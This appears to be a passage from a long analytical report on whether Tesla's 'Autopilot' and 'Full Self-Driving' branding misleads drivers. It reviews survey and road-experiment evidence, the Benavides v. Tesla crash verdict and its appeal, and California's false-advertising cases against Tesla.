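| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Adding "(Supervised)" hardly changed the total share of wrong answers, but it cut the share of people who gave the most dangerous one, that the driver need not pay attention at all, from 12% to 4%. It also cut the share who thought they could take their hands off the wheel from 32% to 22%. The extra word seems to help, but the survey may exaggerate the benefit because its question about attention always showed the supervised version right after the plain one, which made the difference easier to notice.

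Respondents gave the fewest wrong answers about BlueCruise, Ford's system, but also the fewest right ones, because almost half didn't know. Among those who did answer, about half were wrong about BlueCruise and 57% were wrong about Full Self-Driving, so people don't learn from an unfamiliar name that they need to supervise the car.

Some of the people who were wrong about Full Self-Driving had understood the words correctly. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that a system should be called "self-driving" only if the person using it is free to stop paying attention. Moss and colleagues used the same meaning when they asked about "a self-driving car" and counted "full attention" as a wrong answer. Anyone who applied that meaning to Tesla's product name was wrong about how much attention Full Self-Driving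 requires.

### Public confusion in Britain

In a June 2025 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) had already cited three earlier surveys as evidence of confusion to argue for restricting such terms.

In 2018, 53% of British car owners believed they could already buy a car that could drive itself, as did 71% of owners across seven countries. The survey sampled only 1,567 people in total, so the British group was probably a few hundred. Across the whole sample, 11% said they would be tempted to take a brief nap while using assisted driving. A repeat survey of 2,000 British owners in 2022 found that 52% believed they could buy a self-driving car, rising to 77% among those aged 17 to 25. In 2023, the Department for Transport surveyed 4,027 people and found that half were unsure whether a vehicle could legally drive itself,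 while another 26% thought it could.

Only 25% of the people Moss and colleagues surveyed in 2025 believed that such cars were on sale. The lower figure may not reflect a big improvement, because they worded their question differently and asked all adults instead of just car owners, and 22% answered "don't know".

These surveys show that many people are confused, but not that marketing confused them. To explain the confusion, CCAV relies on research suggesting that drivers learn the distinction from the media, advertising and branding, since few consult the Highway Code or study the manual. The government has since chosen eight terms to reserve for vehicles that can legally drive themselves, and Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists them.

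### What regular users believe

Tesla rejected the 2018 name survey, telling Digital Trends that it was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners". That is a fair objection, because few of the drivers in the survey had used a Level 2 system. (Tesla has similarly complained that no consumers testified in California's case against it.)

IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems, and reported the results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

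Owners therefore don't obviously understand these systems better than the public does. Names alone cannot explain these results. Super Cruise had the worst result, although its name misled far fewer people in 2018 than Autopilot's did. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, so design and advertising may matter more than the name.

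ProPILOT Assist's good result may also have other explanations. Most users of the other two systems were men, while ProPILOT's users were split about evenly between men and women. ProPILOT also stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections, whereas the others stop steering. The title of IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that this difference could matter by itself.

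### A road experiment

AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) reports an experiment with 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C., area who had never used a Level 2 system. Researchers briefed half of them on "AutonoDrive", emphasising its capabilities and convenience, and the other half on "DriveAssist", emphasising its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Super Cruise, and neither briefing contained anything false or left out important safety information. Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

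Participants in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car could respond to a construction worker standing in the road, even though the briefing had said it could not. On the highway, they spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and feet away from the pedals. When the system unexpectedly returned control to them, they were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. At the road's 60 mph limit, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds.

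An advertiser could therefore slow drivers' reactions without making a single false statement.

We cannot tell from the experiment how much the name contributed, because the researchers changed the name and the emphasis together. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested a subtler difference in wording by giving 478 people online a text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The "trustworthy" version made car AI seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not significantly change people's judgements about specific scenarios. Wording may therefore affect general attitudes more easily than particular decisions.

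### Whether owners learn from experience

A misleading name would matter much less if owners soon learned the system's limits from on-screen warnings and the car's mistakes, as some surely do. In the 2022 IIHS survey, most users who had received attention reminders found them helpful. But around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some of them had probably confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, but the figure suggests that many had ignored earlier warnings.

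Drivers can also misunderstand the dashboard display. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not yet detected a car ahead, with or without training.

Drivers can even learn the wrong lesson from experience, because dangerous mistakes are rare. If the software makes one every 10,000 miles on average, an owner who drives 1,000 miles a month has a 55% chance of going six months without seeing any. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, many of the differences in belief between the two groups persisted after the drive, and some grew. Users interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) said they felt more at ease over time. One called the system "much better than me driving, honestly", and another felt nervous about going back to manual driving.

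Surveys also provide little evidence that experience corrects people's beliefs. Streetsblog's *Study* (2021) reported that 37% of drivers, but only 32% of Tesla owners, correctly understood what an autonomous car can do. In the Ipsos survey, 52% of people who had driven with a driver-assistance feature were wrong about how much attention Full Self-Driving needs, compared with 38% of those who had not.

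The Ipsos comparison is weak evidence. The features included some as basic as lane-departure warnings, and the people who had used the features were more often young and male. Some respondents may also have answered yes to everything. Among the 3% who claimed to know "a great deal" about self-driving cars, 17% said a driver could sleep or drink alcohol with Autopilot on.

### Inattention without a misleading name

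More accurate names would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to stop watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, cites evidence that drivers pay less attention to the road even with basic driver assistance. After only a couple of hours on public roads, most participants in *Do you trust me?* did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they had not measured trust, and letting the car finish the manoeuvre may have been sensible.

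A product name can hardly explain why Uber's operator in Tempe had a television show playing on a phone, because the operator was paid to supervise a prototype. The driver in the Florida crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* was reaching for a dropped phone, which people also do in cars without automation. A misleading name could still make such lapses longer or more frequent, but none of these studies followed the same drivers for months to find out.

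### How to isolate the effect of a name

To isolate the effect of the name, a study would use the same car, software version and warnings for every driver. It would use invented names so that Tesla's reputation didn't affect the results. Researchers could separate the effect of the name from that of the sales pitch by randomly assigning drivers to four groups, one for each combination of the AAA Foundation's two names and two briefings. Cameras would record where the drivers looked over several months, since an effect that disappeared after a week would matter much less.

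The study would also need more people. Suppose 10% of drivers respond slowly under the modest name and 20% under the grander one. Researchers would need about 200 drivers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 45 for each, as in the AAA Foundation's experiment, they would have the same chance only if about 34% responded slowly under the grander name.

Tesla could test far more cheaply whether a name affects drivers' attention, because its cars already monitor their drivers and it can change a name with a software update. It has already come close to doing so by accident. It adopted the name Tesla Assisted Driving in China by May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026), and later in Europe. American cars kept the old name, Electrek's Fred Lambert noted. If attention warnings became rarer after the change in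 those markets but not in the United States, the new name would be a likely cause.

In Europe, Tesla tightened driver monitoring at about the same time, so a comparison there could not separate the effects of the two changes. China would be a better test if Tesla changed nothing else there at the time, but Tesla would have to release the data.

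## Benavides v. Tesla: advertising as evidence in a fatal crash case

No study has traced the effect of a product's name through to a crash, but courts have to decide individual cases on the evidence they have. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida. The jurors had heard how the company described Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

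### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping its driving package would help with the 100-mile trip from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On April 25 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walk and park. Autopilot was on, keeping the car in its lane and controlling its speed. Most of these facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Beth Bloom, a federal district judge in Miami, decided which claims could go to trial.

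Autopilot kept to 45 mph away from highways. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, which overrode the cruise control but left the steering assistance working. A message on the display warned that the cruise control would not brake. Within about a minute, he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight across and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

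The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. Stopping from 62 mph takes about 180 feet of hard braking (at 7 metres per second squared), so even an instant reaction to that alert would not have stopped the car in time.

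A driver who was watching the road would have had no trouble stopping in time. McGee conceded that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, and a car travelling at 62 mph can stop in about 320 feet, including a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. But the software let them switch it on along Card Sound Road.

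McGee had also been misusing the system for months. When a driver ignores enough warnings to pay attention, the car disables Autosteer for the rest of the drive. The plaintiffs' experts called this a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's records showed all of this, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

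### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla, and Judge Bloom dismissed two of them in June 2025. One of the dismissed claims alleged a manufacturing defect, but nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design.

The other claim, negligent misrepresentation, was the one most directly about false advertising. In Florida, people who bring this claim must show that they themselves relied on the false statement. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and there was no evidence that any of Tesla's statements had reached them. Their lawyers argued that it should be enough if McGee had relied on one, but Judge Bloom held that under Florida law it clearly was not.

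A bystander can therefore rarely sue over a car advertisement itself. Tesla's advertising still entered the case as evidence for the two surviving claims, defective design and failure to warn.

### What an ordinary consumer would expect

Florida plaintiffs can prove a design defect under either of two tests. The state's consumer-expectations test covers any use the maker could reasonably foresee, including unintended ones. The risk-utility test requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

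The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot could be used on roads it was not meant for, it checked drivers' attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and the car did not brake for obstacles outside its lane.

Advertising matters to the consumer-expectations test because buyers learn what a car can do partly from the company selling it. The test concerns an ordinary consumer, not McGee, so it could cover statements he had never heard. According to Tesla's (2025) post-trial motion, Judge Bloom ruled that jurors could hear what Elon Musk had said about Autopilot generally, but should not hear statements that were clearly aspirational or that concerned only fully self-driving cars.

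The plaintiffs could draw on several public claims by Musk and Tesla. In September 2016, Musk said that the car's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense, and that with Autosteer on, the car could most likely brake to a complete stop. He said the type of object did not matter because the system knew it "should not hit that". A month later, he said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a caption in a commercial, Tesla also told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming.

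Other statements were predictions. In a 2017 talk, Musk said that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. Two days before the crash, he said that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly put such predictions before the jury despite the ruling. The lawyers do seem to have overstepped. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the court called them "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context.

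Musk's remarks about braking are much better evidence than the predictions, because they described cars already on sale and a situation quite similar to the Key Largo crash.

McGee testified that Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial. He had probably watched videos about the car online, including one that showed Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. He knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he had to watch the road. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

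That testimony helped both sides. McGee knew he was responsible, as Tesla says, but he also thought he had a backup. A driver who believes both might well risk reaching for a phone for a few seconds.

Tesla objects that ordinary consumers did not expect the features that the plaintiffs wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, likewise argues that consumers did not expect limits on where Autopilot works or cameras that watch the driver. Surely few buyers in 2019 were thinking about either, but the test concerns how safely the product performs, not which parts it contains. A buyer who knows nothing about driver-monitoring cameras can still expect the car not to steer a distracted driver off the end of a road.

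Tesla's better objection is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. Ordinary consumers don't expect a car to stop while they are doing that, and Tesla says that none of the top-rated 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. This is a strong answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the other two, which were about how McGee came to rely on Autopilot on that road.

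The evidence of what consumers believed was weak. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Judge Bloom called that a significant number, but it is only 7%. Like most of those drivers, McGee did not think the car could drive itself, but he still expected it to save him.

### Warnings that the driver had not read

A maker has no duty to warn people of an obvious danger. Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous to stop watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the right question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. The name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements could have made that danger less obvious. This test is also based on a reasonable person, so McGee did not need to have heard the statements.

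Tesla next argued that it had warned drivers anyway. Judge Bloom treated the display messages differently from the manual. Under Florida law, the display messages were instructions rather than warnings because they told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what might happen if he didn't.

The manual did mention serious injury and death. In it, Tesla wrote that the cruise control was "not a collision warning or avoidance system" and that above 50 mph it might fail to brake for some stationary vehicles. Musk's remarks about radar gave a quite different impression of the car.

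McGee had not read the manual. That would normally defeat a failure-to-warn claim, because he would not have read a better warning in the same place either. Florida courts make an exception when the warning went unread because of how the manufacturer presented it. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, and Judge Bloom left the issue to the jury.

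This looks like the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Tesla replies that the manual was one touch away and that McGee had never read the paper manuals for his other cars. The display messages are a better basis for the claim because every driver sees them, and Tesla could have added a warning, at almost no cost, that ignoring them could kill someone. It is unclear whether that would have changed McGee's behaviour, given his 23 strikeouts.

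### Why a driver who was 67% at fault did not clear Tesla

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial. The jury still had to assign him a share of the fault, and that share reduced the damages Tesla owed.

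Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. But under Florida law, a company can be liable for a defect that was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only or main cause. McGee's carelessness would have cleared Tesla completely only if the jury had found that Autopilot's design was not a substantial factor.

The victims' status as bystanders made a big difference. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, the same 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so blaming the driver is still a good defence in the typical case. It worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which involved a driver who had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face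 Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

In the example of the robotaxi turning left, the company also paid a third of the harm, which made a negligent choice profitable. Punitive damages reverse that incentive by raising what Tesla owes to 1.9 times the harm that the jury found. A company that expected to pay that much after every such crash would have good reason to be careful.

### What the punitive damages were for

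Punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others rather than compensate the victim. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In a case about a car's design, the maker's conduct must have shown "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter".

Judge Bloom let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages partly because of NTSB advice issued after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The agency had recommended that carmakers confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had not done this, although there was evidence that it could have. Bloom also cited public statements in which Tesla had arguably misrepresented Autopilot's risks and limitations. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find from this evidence that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life for the sake of developing its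 product and maximizing profit.

According to Tesla, Judge Bloom had ruled by the end of the trial that Musk's statements could not support punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them and so they had not caused the crash. Jurors could therefore use the statements to decide what an ordinary consumer would expect, but not to decide how much to punish Tesla.

Formally, the $200 million is not a penalty for overstated claims, but the jurors probably could not keep the two uses of the advertising evidence separate. Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers asked in closing arguments for an award that would make the company choose its words more carefully.

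The jury may instead have been punishing Tesla for its handling of data from the crashed car. The plaintiffs spent much of the trial accusing the company of covering up that data, although Judge Bloom had found no bad faith. Cummings told the press afterwards that, in her opinion, the jury had understood the punitive damages to be about the data.

In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled for Tesla in a very similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, about a death in a 2018 Model 3 with Autopilot. The court held that the plaintiff could not ask for punitive damages, because Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because, she wrote, there appeared to be no evidence in that case that Tesla had known of the dangers, that other makers had avoided them, or that Tesla could have fixed them. Tesla replies that the *Banner*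 plaintiff had offered much the same evidence, after full discovery.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), which does not appear to have ruled yet.

Tesla had asked Judge Bloom for judgment in its favour, arguing that the car was not defective, the warnings were adequate, and McGee alone caused the crash. Failing that, it wanted a new trial. It said the evidence about Musk, the data and other Autopilot crashes had inflamed the jury. It also argued that because the jurors had not said which theory of liability they accepted, the whole verdict must be set aside if any one theory was unsound. If the appeals court agrees with that last argument, the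 plaintiffs could lose the verdict on their stronger claims about the design because of their weak claim about the manual.

Tesla also argues that the punitive award is too large. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about which compensation figure to use. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which puts the cap at $387 million, well above the award. Tesla counts only its own share, which lowers the cap to about $128 million, well below the award. Tesla also argues that the federal Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, a ratio of one to one.

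| If the appeals court decides that | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| The cap is three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| The limit is one to one | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages are due | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the trial, Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, Electrek (2026) reported. If Tesla gets the punitive damages thrown out entirely, it will pay less than that, not counting legal fees.

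Two outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies warn that manufacturers will leave out useful safety technology if adding one feature exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more. They point out that extra features have drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off, and it is a good reason for a court to be careful about the braking claim, but it has little to do with keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

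The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, wrote only about punitive damages. It wants the court to rule them out whenever a maker has complied with industry standards, has taken steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The last condition would protect makers of driver assistance almost completely, because the supervising driver will usually deserve most of the blame for a crash in a Level 2 car.

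Tesla seems to have a good chance of winning some relief on the punitive damages. *Banner* is similar to this case, and a federal court hearing a claim under Florida law is supposed to reach the same result a Florida court would.

### A use that Tesla forbade and the car allowed

The main question in the case is whether a manufacturer is at fault for a customer's foreseeable misuse of its product when its advertising encouraged the misuse but its manual forbade it.

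Tesla argues that nobody can make a foolproof car. Any safety feature, "from the seatbelt on up", may embolden somebody, and makers would stop adding them if they had to pay for the results. Tesla says the manual was clear and that McGee broke its rules and several traffic laws at once. It also says that over 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance, and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to approved roads. The Cadillac's system was also hands-free, so its maker had more reason to limit where it could be used. Industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system.

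The plaintiffs reply that makers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. Tesla needed little foresight here, because its own records showed McGee being careless 23 times.

The manual supports Tesla on the question of warnings, but it is also evidence that Tesla knew Autosteer was unsuitable for roads like this one. Tesla argues that a restriction to certain roads would have made little sense for its system, which followed lane markings instead of maps. But the car was already limiting its speed to 45 mph because Card Sound Road was not a highway, so it evidently had some way of distinguishing highways from other roads. Tesla also argues that restricting Autopilot would have deprived drivers of a safety feature on other roads, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's own instruction in the manual not to use it there.

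The comparison with other carmakers is less persuasive because they sold their systems differently. When NHTSA later investigated Autopilot, it found that other companies generally used more modest names, with words like "assist". Even if Tesla's design was ordinary for 2019, the way Tesla described it was unusual. A maker that gives people more reason to trust a system should expect them to rely on it more, and may need stronger safeguards than a competitor with the same hardware.

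If Tesla had called the same system Lane Assist and Musk had never said anything about it, the claim about consumer expectations would have been much weaker, and the danger of relying on the system would have been more obvious. The plaintiffs could still have complained that the car let McGee use the system on the wrong road and switch it back on after every strikeout. But if Tesla had kept the name and the publicity and blocked Autosteer on Card Sound Road, McGee would have had to steer for himself, and it is hard to see what the jury could have blamed Tesla for.

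The design therefore seems to have been the main fault, and the advertising seems to have aggravated it. The advertising made the misuse easier to foresee and harder to excuse, but Tesla could have prevented this particular misuse without changing its advertising.

Causation is more doubtful. People without Autopilot also drop their phones, and some of them run the stop sign at that junction. Cummings conceded that McGee might have been using his phone anyway and that no study showed Autopilot drivers reaching for dropped objects more often. The research on driver attention makes the plaintiffs' story plausible in general, but it cannot show what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Their best argument is probably that it is hard to search the floor for long at 62 mph on a dark road without help keeping the car in its lane. A jury could reasonably have accepted or rejected that argument.

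### Cars with no supervising driver

The verdict has little bearing on robotaxis. The plaintiffs' case was about how Tesla's design affected a human supervisor, and a robotaxi doesn't have one. If a Cybercab caused the same crash, no driver would share the blame, as McGee did when he was assigned 67% of it, and Tesla might have to pay for all of the harm. The advertising would matter less, since people already expect a driverless taxi to stop at the end of a road.

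The jury also did not decide how carefully software has to drive. Both surviving claims were in strict liability, so jurors did not have to consider whether Autopilot had driven as a reasonable person would, or whether a company that promises exceptional safety owes more care in negligence. The verdict does not bind other courts. A ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would carry weight in federal cases under Florida law, but the Florida Supreme Court has the final say on that law.

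A privately owned car that can drive unsupervised but still has pedals would be a harder case than the Cybercab, because its owner might press the accelerator, as McGee did, while the software kept steering. McGee was legally the driver whether or not he pressed the accelerator, so the Miami jury never had to decide whether pressing it made him the driver.

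## California's false-advertising cases against Tesla

The Florida plaintiffs could not sue Tesla over the advertising itself, because none of it had reached them. That problem did not arise in two California cases. The DMV accused Tesla of misleading the public about its driver-assistance systems and won in December 2025. Customers who had paid for those systems sued for their money back, but ten months after the DMV's win, an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group.

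### The words that the DMV challenged

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. It objected to the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's statement, made mainly on its website since May 2021, that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive themselves then and still cannot.

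The DMV did not name a statute when it announced its decision. It was probably relying on section 11713 of the Vehicle Code, which forbids licensed carmakers and dealers from publishing statements they know, or should know, are untrue or misleading. Tesla holds both kinds of licence, so the DMV could threaten its right to build and sell cars in California.

Early in the case, Tesla argued that the DMV had acted too late. The department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The delay is embarrassing for the DMV, but it did not make the advertising any less misleading to buyers. In June 2024, an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the advertising was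 misleading, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, took evidence for five days in July 2025. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the main findings.

The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, but surveys have found many people who do.

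The case against the name "Autopilot" was less clear-cut. Tesla has long said that the word refers to aircraft systems, which also need a pilot, and the judge agreed that the name was not unambiguously false. But a reasonable person could still conclude that a car on Autopilot did not need constant attention, and the judge placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. The aircraft comparison doesn't help Tesla much, because a pilot at cruising altitude usually has far longer to respond than a driver does. Even a buyer who understands the comparison may therefore pay too little attention to the road.

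Tesla argued that the sentence about trips described what the company intended to achieve, but the judge pointed out that Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense.

Tesla also relied on its disclaimers, which evidently did not persuade the judge. They should have helped more with "Autopilot" than with "Full Self-Driving", because a disclaimer can clarify an ambiguous name but can only contradict a false one. Yet Tesla could keep "Full Self-Driving" once it had added "(Supervised)", while it had to stop using "Autopilot". One reason may be that Tesla had already put "(Supervised)" in the name itself before the hearing, where it was hard to miss, and doesn't seem to have tried the same with "Autopilot".

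### A penalty that Tesla could avoid

The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called that "draconian", but the judge saw no reason to believe Tesla would otherwise stop. The judge decided against making Tesla compensate its customers because nobody had put a figure on their losses.

On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, which would have closed a factory that builds about half a million cars a year. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

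Tesla met the deadline. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026) lists two changes, both to Tesla's wording. Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it had earlier changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

Tesla also changed what it sold, though the DMV does not appear to have asked it to. In January it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. In February it stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription at $99 a month, which would take almost seven years to add up to $8,000. Electrek noted that the change also helps Tesla because monthly subscribers pay for what the software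 does now, so Tesla no longer has to promise that the car will one day drive itself.

### Tesla's challenge to the decision

Even so, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set aside the DMV's order and let it use the old names again. The complaint, No. 26STCP00629, is dated February 13, a day before the deadline and four days before the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied.

Tesla mainly objects to the DMV's evidence. No consumer testified, and Tesla says the DMV "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*. According to Gear Crushers' *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*, Tesla also says the professor was neither a marketing expert nor a linguist. Tesla adds that the DMV offered no proof that the systems were unsafe.

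The lack of consumer witnesses weakens the case but probably doesn't defeat it. A regulator has to show only that a claim is likely to mislead, not that it misled a particular person. The judge also had survey evidence, some of it from Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reported that in Tesla's own poll, roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Electrek is a harsh critic of Tesla's marketing, and "partly confused" could include harmless mistakes, but a third is a large share if some of those buyers were confused about whether they had to watch the road.

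Tesla replied that the disclaimers would have corrected any confusion. It told the court that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the system did not make the car autonomous.

Tesla also argues that the order violates its First Amendment right to free speech. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising but not false or misleading advertising, so this argument adds little for "Full Self-Driving Capability", which the DMV could forbid if the name was false. Tesla has a better case on "Autopilot", because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that states may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if a business could present it without deceiving people. A court might ask why a qualifier was enough for one name but not for the other. The DMV could answer that the judge found "Autopilot" actually misleading as Tesla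 had used it, and that Tesla never proposed a qualified version.

Tesla's remaining objections concern procedure. It says it did not get a fair hearing, partly because the judge sent the proposed decision to the DMV without Tesla's knowledge. The DMV did act as both accuser and final decision-maker, but this is common in licensing cases, and court review is the usual safeguard. At the July hearing, Tesla also claimed a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, according to the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025). That claim was unlikely to succeed because the Supreme Court has never applied the amendment to the states.

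The DMV has said it will defend the judge's findings in court. The court had not announced a hearing date by late February 2026 and does not appear to have ruled since.

Tesla has reason to fight the order even after obeying it, because the finding could cost the company more than the name change did. Lawyers in crash cases, like those who won the $243 million verdict in Miami, would like to tell a jury that a state agency found the name "Autopilot" misleading.

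### The promise about hardware

In early 2017, a Californian named Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 for two software packages on a new Model S, including $3,000 for the Full Self-Driving package. He sued in 2022. Most of what follows comes from *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), an order in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed LoSavio to represent other buyers as well.

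The case is mainly about Tesla's claim, on its website from October 2016 to August 2024, that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving at a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver". LoSavio says this was false. Tesla has upgraded its cars' computers and cameras more than once since first making the claim. Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers of some customers who had bought the Full Self-Driving package, and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought" it.

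That remark is damaging, but it concerned only one generation of hardware. LoSavio's technical expert therefore argued more broadly that all the cars lacked the right sensors, such as lidar, and that their existing sensors would fail in bad weather. Tesla objected that different cars had different equipment. Its robotaxi service may have strengthened that objection, because if a recent Model Y can drive itself, the advertising claim could be true of newer cars and false of older ones.

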